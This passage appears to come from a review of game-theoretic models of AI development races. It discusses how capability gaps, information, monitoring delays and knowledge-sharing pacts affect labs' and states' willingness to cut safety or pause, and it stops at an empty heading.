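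A lead that produces income makes the leader take more risk only if the income depends on continuing to advance, either because the rival is still advancing or because each further advance is worth as much as the last. For AI companies the first condition seems easy to meet, since a pause by one company does not stop the others and any company that pauses can resume. It is harder to judge whether further advances will remain as valuable.

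### How much the prospect of a lead adds

Gan's model indicates how strong this motive might be, although none of its labs starts with a lead. Three labs develop AI through a takeoff period, which begins with a system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. The earlier a lab finishes relative to the others, the larger its expected share of a commercial prize.

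In the baseline calculation, three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one rule set all three labs' research shares to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a probability of about 4%. The labs race faster than that because they compete for the prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two probabilities. Removing it second closes less, and the average over both orders is 65%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average is 44%.

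These figures are weak evidence about real companies. The takeoff length and the probability of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to put half of their computing power into research, which means competition automatically accounts for any of that racing the other motives don't explain.

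If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow down to the pace of the common rule. A permanent tie is therefore much safer in this model than a tie in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team can break the tie by cutting its safety a little. Gan adds that, in practice, labs release AI models after a delay and keep some research private.

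### Pre-emption when waiting buys safety

A lead can also be dangerous if a racer expects to lose it soon. In a pre-emption race, each player wants to move just before the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive tasks people can.

Waiting makes deployment safer in this model. After safety research lasting a time τ, the probability that the system is safe is

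π = 1 − exp(−λτ),

where λ is the speed of learning. (In this model λ is not a hazard rate.) If λ is 0.5 a year, the probability is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 86% after four. Each year adds less than the one before, but an early deployment is very dangerous.

Two identical players can each deploy a system worth *V* at a cost *I*. If the system is unsafe, it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the first player to deploy takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

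π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the player that deploys and

−(1 − π)*D* for the other.

The disaster term is the same in both lines because the player that holds back suffers just as much from its rival's mistake as from its own. The term therefore cancels when the two payoffs are compared, and deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that π is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and *V* is 25. The first to deploy expects 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and the other expects −20. Each player would rather deploy first than let its rival do it, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. The next table gives the values of *V* above which different decisions make sense.

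| Cost of a disaster to each player | Deploying beats letting the rival deploy | Deploying first has a positive expected payoff | The two players gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 12.5 | Above 37.5 | Above 62.5 |
| 1,000 | Above 12.5 | Above 262.5 | Above 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two values the "suicide region". A player whose system has a value in this range deploys it even though the player expects a loss from doing so. The range widens as disasters become more damaging, because greater damage raises the value at which deployment is worthwhile but not the value at which a player deploys.

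Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not strike first survives as long as its enemy does not strike either, so all the harm a nuclear war would do is a reason not to strike. In the AGI race as Tan describes it, holding back protects nobody, because the rival will deploy anyway.

### Why volatility drops out

Tan's result may seem to conflict with a standard finding in investment economics. When the value of an irreversible investment is volatile, a firm usually does better to wait until it knows more. Competition reduces the value of waiting, but enough uncertainty can still lead rivals to delay investing.

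In Tan's model, the value of AGI, *V*, also moves randomly over time, but the formulas for deployment don't include the size of its fluctuations or its average growth. The formulas compare the payoffs at the moment of deployment, which depend on the current value of *V*, not on how it got there. Tan concludes that the results would be the same if *V* could jump suddenly or became more volatile as it grew.

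This conclusion is limited because Tan's model compares deploying now with being second now, so it cannot show how volatility affects the choice between deploying now and deploying later. Tan leaves calculating the value of waiting and the best time to deploy to future research. The model also differs from the long shots discussed earlier, where the racers choose the variance and it changes the gap between them. In Tan's model, the randomness affects both players' prize in the same way and never puts either one ahead.

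The cancellation has the same limitation, because it requires the rival to be about to deploy a system that is exactly as dangerous. Suppose both players in the example instead waited until π was 0.95, and each then had an even chance of deploying first. The expected loss from a disaster would fall from 20 to 5, and each player would expect about 1.9 (ignoring discounting) instead of −10 or −20. The disaster would then matter a great deal to the decision. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also in such a race, but they can respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down themselves.

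### Whether a gap plays any part in Tan's model

The players in Tan's formal model are identical except in how safe each believes the two systems would be, so the model has no capability gap. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first has the added benefit of preventing a more dangerous deployment. In the example with *D* = 100, that benefit is worth 10, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for a prize of any value. Greater concern about disaster makes such a player more eager to deploy.

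The same formula covers the reverse case, which Tan does not consider. If a player accepts that its own system would be safe with probability 0.7 and its rival's with probability 0.8, it would deploy first only for a prize above about 29, compared with about 14 if the two systems were equally safe. A laggard that admitted to understanding the technology less well would therefore be more willing to let the leader go first. However, both players may believe that they are the safer one.

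Tan discusses capability gaps only in words, and supports the common-sense view that a larger lead means less risk. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader has no reason to pre-empt it and can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result because Tan's leader earns nothing from its lead before it deploys, so it loses no income by waiting. Waiting also does not let the rival catch up within the period that the monitoring covers.

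The protection ends as the leader gets close to deploying safely. A laggard that can see this may deploy an unsafe system at the last moment to avoid losing everything, which Tan calls "breakout". Stafford and colleagues' laggard gambles for a similar reason. Tan does not model how large a lead would keep the leader patient, or how close the leader must be to safe deployment before a breakout becomes likely. Both also depend on how accurately the players can measure the gap.

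## Not knowing how large the gap is

Racers can misjudge the gap. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him to show how uncertainty about a rival can drive a race. Most of the models so far assume that each racer knows exactly where its rival stands. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model and compare what happens when racers know more or less about each other.

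### Luck and decisiveness

Two states compete under the rules of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the same payoffs and the same enmity, *e*. A state's performance, *k*, is its capability, *x*, minus its safety level, *s*, and capabilities again fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ* with equal likelihood. The difference is that the state with the better performance only has a better chance of winning. State 1 wins with probability

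exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 73% if it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when the remaining steps are clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when a bomb would be ready. It then spent far more on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that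 an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry.

The effect of decisiveness is easiest to see when two states are level and know it. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the gain is *mesε*/4. The cost is the extra risk in the half of races it would have won anyway, ε/2. The two are equal at

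*s* = 2/(*me*),

or at full safety if that is more than 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level rivals choose a safety of 0.74 if *m* is 3, 0.37 if it is 6 and 0.22 if it is 10.

The next table extends this to unequal states that can see each other's capability, giving the probability of disaster at an enmity of 0.9. The values come from solving Emery-Xu and colleagues' model numerically and do not appear in their paper.

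| Gap | *m* = 3 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |

Risk falls as the gap grows in every column, so luck alone does not overturn the simple result. Luck does make a close race much less dangerous. At a gap of 0.5, however, risk is higher with *m* = 10 than with no luck. The leader chooses a safety of about 0.53 and the laggard only 0.18, but the laggard still wins about a fifth of the time through luck.

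### Three degrees of knowledge

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues. In the no-information case, a state knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. In the private-information case, it knows only its own, and in the public-information case, both states know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

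Armstrong and colleagues solve all three cases for races without luck. With no information, two teams choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, which adds ε*es*/*μ* to its expected payoff, while the extra risk subtracts ε/2. These effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), or the teams choose full safety if that value is more than 1.

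With private information, a team with capability *x* chooses safety *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to full safety. A capable team is probably ahead, so it can take more precautions than a weak team, which is probably behind. With public information, the leader's safety depends only on the gap.

The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | *μ* | No information | Private | Public |
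|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As *μ* rises, capability matters more relative to corner-cutting, so every case becomes safer. At every value of *μ*, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information" and conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about these capabilities.

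The model's own formulas qualify that conclusion. Public information is safer than private information only until *μ* reaches about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5, or about 1.44 at an enmity of 0.9. Above these values private information is safer, because a reckless winner is then rare. With private information, the winner is reckless only if its capability is low. Since the stronger team wins, this requires both teams to have low capability, and the chance of that falls as 1/*μ*². With public information, the winner is reckless whenever its rival is close, and the chance of a close rival falls only as 1/*μ*.

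Private information also changes the effect of extra competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At a *μ* of 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five teams are weak.

### Learning where the rival stands

Suppose enmity is 0.9, *μ* is 1.44 and luck plays no part. A state with a capability of 1.2 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.63. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, the gap is 0.9 and it can raise its safety to 1. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.1, the gap is only 0.1 and it cuts its safety to 0.11.

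Racers who learn the gap ease off if they are far apart and cut corners sharply if they are close together. Whether more openness is safer on average depends on which effect is larger, and Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on decisiveness. In their example, with the same enmity and *μ*, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6.

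Decisiveness matters more with public information because the danger comes mainly from level rivals. A small cut in safety changes the odds most for them, so they become much more careful when luck matters more. With private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which expect to be some way behind. A change in decisiveness affects their chances less, so they raise their safety slowly as luck matters more. Luck also lets these careless states win more often.

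Secrecy may have little advantage in decisive races. With the example's values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 0.495 whether information is private or public. So in this example, public information is clearly worse only over a middle range of decisiveness.

The no-information case is never riskier than the private one, because a state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell when a gamble would benefit it. With the same numbers, the no-information risk is 20% without luck, 11% at *m* = 10 and zero once *m* is below about 4.8. This is hard to use as policy, though, since a government can't keep a company from knowing how good its own engineers are.

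Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing state contribute to the danger, as it would if both states carried out risky tests. Risk then rises in all three cases, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and so takes fewer. If each state's precautions count for half of overall safety, the risk with no information and no luck rises from 20% to 56%. With private information, the loser also tends to be the weaker and more careless state, which adds to the danger.

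### Four historical races

The article matches each combination of gap and knowledge with a historical case.

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American air force analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the United States was slightly behind, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons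 secret, and no rival sped up in response.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the four combinations. The evidence is also mostly about how fast states built things rather than how carefully. The missile case involved deception, which the model leaves out. In the model, states may not know a rival's capability, but they never believe a false claim about it.

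### A lead built in secret

Companies can usually see what their rivals have released but not what they are still testing. Fudenberg and Koh add this limit to their pacing model, in which firms can keep to the safety threshold or race past it. In this version, each firm keeps a new system internal for a fixed lag, *L*, before deploying it. The system earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after deployment.

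Suppose both firms have been pacing. Each will keep pacing as long as its rival's deployed systems are consistent with pacing, and will otherwise race forever. If one firm secretly starts racing at time 0, its rival notices nothing until time *L*, when the first system from the faster programme comes out. The rival then races too, but its own faster systems come out only at time 2*L*. Between *L* and 2*L*, the cheating firm's deployed capability pulls ahead at a speed of 1 − *g*, where *g* is the speed at which the safety threshold rises. The cheating firm ends up with a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), and keeps it because both firms race at the same speed from then on.

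Per unit of current profit, pacing is worth *P*(0) = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), as before. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

*B*(*L*) = [1 − exp(−*qL*)]/*q* + exp(−*qL*)/(*q* + β(1 − *g*)), where *q* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ.

The first term covers the period in which the rival's deployed systems still come from pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. The next table uses the values from the earlier pacing example: α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9.

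| Lag | Hidden lead | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

With no lag, the rival responds at once and cheating is worth no more than racing together. Pacing survives only up to a lag of *L** ≈ 0.61. Fudenberg and Koh do not report this number, which comes from solving *B*(*L**) = *P*(0) with the example's values. At that lag, a firm that cheats would end up earning about 2.5 times as much as its rival. One unit of time in the model is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, so 0.61 does not correspond to a particular number of months.

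The longest lag at which pacing can survive rises steeply with the hazard. In the same example, it is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.87 at 0.95. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, no lag is short enough, and at or above the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can survive any lag. However, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The threat to race after a discovery has to be credible, since racing would expose the threatening firm to disaster as well. It is credible in the example because giving up one unit of capability would lower the logarithm of a firm's profit by 2 but reduce its cumulative hazard by at most 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The firm is therefore better off racing, whatever it believes about its rival's hidden progress.

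Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress. They mention that evaluators such as the research organisation METR, embedded in a company, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal systems before release.

Two of the model's simplifications affect how well this applies to real companies. In the model, systems are harmless until a firm deploys them, but a real company may use a system internally for months and give it access to its code and computers. A secret race could then be dangerous before anyone outside knew of it. This would also make cheating less attractive, because the cheating firm would face the danger before earning any extra profit. The model also assumes that each firm measures its rival's deployed capability exactly. If a firm mistook an ordinary release for evidence of racing, the rule would start a permanent race that nobody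 intended.

### Not knowing whether a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. If the firms see each other's decisions at once, the race ends by a fixed point. Fudenberg and Koh then ask what happens if a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until it gets that news, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

When one firm stops, its rival keeps advancing until it notices. The firm that stopped first therefore falls behind by one unit of capability for each unit of time the rival takes to notice, and it never catches up.

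One of the paper's examples uses α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1. The danger is high enough that each firm would rather stop immediately if the other did too. As multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74. The next table, calculated with the paper's formula, shows what a firm gets by stopping first if its rival will stop as soon as it notices.

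| Average delay before the rival notices | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 |
| 15 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 4.68 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 |

If the average delay is longer than 15, stopping first is worth less than racing. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and a disaster is certain. If the average delay is shorter, every equilibrium of this example ends the race in finite time.

Even then, each firm would prefer its rival to stop first. With an average delay of 1, a firm gets 6.88 instead of 4.68 if its rival has already stopped and it keeps racing until it finds out. Both firms may therefore keep racing, each waiting for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that this wait shrinks as monitoring improves, since a firm gains little from outlasting a rival that will soon notice, while both lose value for as long as they keep racing. If monitoring is fast enough, the firms overshoot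 the point where the race would end with perfect monitoring by an expected amount that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### When faster monitoring makes stopping harder

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that do not trust each other to be rational. A firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

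Suppose the firms plan to stop at the same moment. A firm can stop as planned, or keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. With an average delay of 2.5, waiting for confirmation is worth 5 if the rival is rational, which is 5 less than stopping together. If the rival never stops, stopping as planned costs the firm 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44. The firm therefore stops as planned only if

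5*p* > 0.44(1 − *p*),

where *p* is its trust in its rival. This requires *p* to be at least 8%. If the average delay is 1.25, confirmation comes sooner and the loss from waiting falls to 3.57, so the required trust rises to 10.9%.

Faster monitoring has the opposite effect on a firm deciding whether to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. The table gives the trust needed for each way of ending the race, calculated from the paper's formulas.

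| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Two firms with a trust of about 8.3%, close to a case the paper works through, can stop together when the delay is 2.5, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. With a delay of 1.25, they trust each other too little to stop together or for one to stop first, so racing forever is the only outcome. With a delay of 0.5, a firm is willing to stop first. Shortening the delay through better monitoring therefore rules out stopping together before it makes stopping first possible.

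Monitoring cannot fully replace trust. Even if firms saw every stop immediately, a firm in this example would stop first only if its trust were above about 4.7%. When trust is above the level needed to stop first, the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. Doubling those odds from the threshold cuts the limit to a quarter.

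The required levels of trust are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, which carries a 63% chance of disaster within one unit of time. With a milder hazard or a smaller reward for stopping, firms would need to trust each other more. The model also treats trust as fixed at the start, apart from what a firm infers from its rival's silence, so firms cannot build trust by slowing down a little and waiting to see whether the other does the same.

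## When an agreement to slow down can hold

The firms in the last two sections slow down only when they benefit from it, given what they expect a rival to do, and neither offers the other anything in return. States can also make agreements. Because no court can force a great power to keep its word, an agreement between rivals has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The capability gap can have different effects on the leader's and the laggard's incentives to keep it.

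If the laggard gets nothing for stopping, a wider gap makes it less willing to stop. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either pause or race. Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be before a state will pause when its rival does. The table gives this threshold as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty.

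| Gap | Leader pauses if a catastrophe costs at least | Laggard pauses if it costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 3.6 |

As the gap grows, the leader becomes easier to persuade to pause and the laggard harder. A mutual pause is therefore easiest in this model when neither side is ahead. Stafford and Trager's bargain gives the laggard another reason to stop.

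### A bargain over knowledge

In each period of Stafford and Trager's model, two states decide whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with some fixed probability. It may also cause a failure that harms both states, like the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly destroyed more than a trillion dollars of wealth.

The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Nobody knows how many discoveries away it is. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same probability of being that breakthrough, however many came before it. After the race ends, the winner gains a fixed amount in every period and the loser suffers a fixed loss.

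Ordinary discoveries also bring a benefit in every later period. The leader gets all of it while only the leader has the discovery, and the two split it equally once the laggard has it as well. At the end of each period, the leader can share some or all of the knowledge that the laggard lacks. The laggard runs no risk of failure with this knowledge because the leader has already tested it.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard does research, both return to racing permanently, a punishment known as a grim trigger. This requires strategies that depend on past behaviour, which a Markov perfect equilibrium excludes.

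The leader becomes certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gives up its chance of being first but gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both face fewer failures, because only one state is trying out new technology.

### Why cash can fail where sharing works

The leader can't keep the laggard out of the race by paying it over time, because the gap widens with every discovery the leader makes. Suppose the laggard would give up by itself once it was five discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying without restarting the race. A laggard four discoveries behind would foresee this and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee that in turn and stop paying at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the start, so the states never make the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can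 take the money and keep racing.

Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. The laggard's threat to resume the race stays as strong as it was at the start, so the leader always has a reason to keep the agreement.

Cash can work if discoveries are rare, since even a laggard that is one discovery away from losing its payments may expect to receive many more payments first. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only cash works and others in which only sharing does. Sharing works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

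### A pact that works only at a gap of two

In one of the paper's examples, each state makes a discovery in 40% of the periods in which it does research, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Each state's research gives both sides an expected loss of 0.25 per period from failures. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both states value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now.

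Stafford and Trager report that the laggard refuses the pact at a gap of one discovery, both sides accept it at two, and the leader refuses it at three or more. Solving the model with these numbers gives the same answers and also shows how strongly each side prefers its choice. Gains are in units of one period's research cost, and the leader's gain is measured just after a discovery, when it has to decide whether to share.

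| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.2 |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. As the gap widens, that chance shrinks and the free knowledge becomes more attractive.

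The leader, by contrast, becomes less willing to share a discovery as the gap grows. Keeping the discovery to itself earns it an extra 0.45 per period, worth about 8.6 over the whole future. But it then has to race, and it might lose. During the race, both states cause failures and the laggard's discoveries reduce the leader's earnings. At a gap of 1, these drawbacks outweigh the gain, so the leader prefers to share. At a gap of 3, the laggard is too small a threat to make sharing worthwhile.

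### When the laggard is hopeless

The value of ordinary discoveries determines whether a very large gap helps. The next table varies that value and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Value of an ordinary discovery per period | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A laggard that is far enough behind stops without a pact |
| 0.4 | A pact holds at any gap of 2 or more |
| 0.6 | A pact holds at gaps of 2 to 5 |
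| 0.9 | A pact holds only at a gap of 2 |
| 1.2 | No pact holds at any gap |

Below 0.33, a laggard with almost no chance of reaching transformative AI first cannot cover its costs from ordinary discoveries alone. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would keep doing research however far behind it was, but the leader shares at any distance to avoid the failures that a racing laggard would cause. Stafford and Trager call both outcomes the Hopeless Laggard effect. Both fit the common-sense view that a large lead reduces the danger.

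Above 0.5, the leader gains more by keeping its discoveries to itself than it loses from a distant laggard's failures. A pact can then hold only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader but not so close that the laggard prefers to race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears in their computations when discoveries are frequent enough, ordinary benefits are in a middle range, each discovery is unlikely to be the final one, and the stakes of the race are high.

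### Why higher stakes help

One might expect states to compromise more easily when less is at stake. In this model, low stakes can rule out a pact.

| Loser's loss per period | Laggard accepts at a gap of | Leader accepts at a gap of | Pact holds at a gap of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | None | None |
| 2 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 or more | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 or more | 1 to 3 | 3 |

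The rows for losses of 1 and 4 match cases in the paper, and the other two come from the same calculation. The laggard always accepts if the gap is large enough, because its chance of winning falls towards zero as the gap grows. When the loss is only 1, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries, even if the laggard is right behind it. A larger loss gives the leader a reason to share them in return for the laggard's agreement.

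Higher stakes do not make an agreement easier to hold at every gap, because they also make the laggard keener to win. Two states with a gap of 2 and a loss of 4 can hold an agreement, but if the loss rises to 8, the laggard would rather race. Stafford and Trager caution that knowledge in their model comes in whole steps, and that with finer steps a laggard almost level with the leader might always refuse an agreement.

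### Cheating, and a nuclear precedent

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption for one side at a time. If the laggard can do research in secret, it risks exposure whenever that research causes a failure. A pact can survive if transformative AI is likely to take a long time or if failures are frequent or costly. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. Such a pact holds for some parameter values, but it may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

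The paper's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1958, American intelligence judged several countries capable of building nuclear weapons within a decade. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading, but many countries objected to giving up the bomb without getting anything in return. The version that the United Nations approved in June 1968 also promised them civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. In their view, the nuclear powers conceded because some states were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close.

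The case shows that states can make this kind of trade, but it is weak evidence about the gap. The nuclear powers already had the weapon, whereas in the model nobody has reached the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same treaty as their example of rivals that are far apart, which suggests how loosely one can measure a historical gap. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The AI bargain carries a similar danger, because the knowledge that keeps the laggard content also helps it stay close enough to catch the leader.

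### The time that a lead buys

In the basic version of that model, each side sees a breach at once, but in practice a side that cheats might get a head start before the other side notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging AI agreements by how much breaking one first would raise a side's chance of winning. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar measure, the number of months a country has to respond before a rival that secretly resumes development overtakes it.

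The answer depends on diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the laggard. In Gan's model, the laggard advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the laggard's own research adds *a* per month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap and the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the laggard catches up after

*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months.

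Suppose the leader is six months ahead and advances one unit a month, so the gap is 6 units. The laggard keeps pace by gaining 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which closes 13.3% of the current gap each month. When the leader halts, the laggard at first still gains a full unit a month, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. At a gap of 3, diffusion adds only 0.4 a month, and near the end the laggard has little but its own slow research. Catching up takes about 12 months, compared with 6 for a laggard that had kept pace through its own research alone.

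Gan's main calculation, in which research accelerates, also uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Gan takes these from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, citing it for a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind American ones, which is consistent with the assumed lead. Neither source measures diffusion. Gan infers from the two assumed times that diffusion accounts for 81% of the laggard's progress at the start.

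A leader that pauses alone can therefore stop for up to 12 months before the laggard overtakes it. Policy can lengthen this period by slowing diffusion or the laggard's own research. In Gan's calculation, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### Why the time runs out

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but they keep building data centres. In the model, the computing power available for research doubles every six months, so the later a laggard breaks the agreement, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up.

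| Months into the pause | Time for a cheating laggard to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (expected findings per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

To calculate the last column, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. If monitors catch the cheating in time, both countries race. Cheating therefore has no advantage if monitors catch at least 32% of cases in time, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. The less time monitors have, the more intensive the monitoring must be.

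The benefit of the agreement limits how much countries will spend on that monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, which justifies at most 0.056 findings per month under Gan's assumed costs. At that rate, monitoring takes 6.9 months to catch 32% of cheats. The laggard's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause, and the agreement no longer holds after that.

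| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

In the row for cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. Safety research helps by making cooperation safer, which gives both countries more to lose from cheating.

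Monitoring that catches 32% of cheating is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway still goes undetected 68% of the time. A government that could not accept those odds would need more monitoring than the table shows.

### Near-equal rivals

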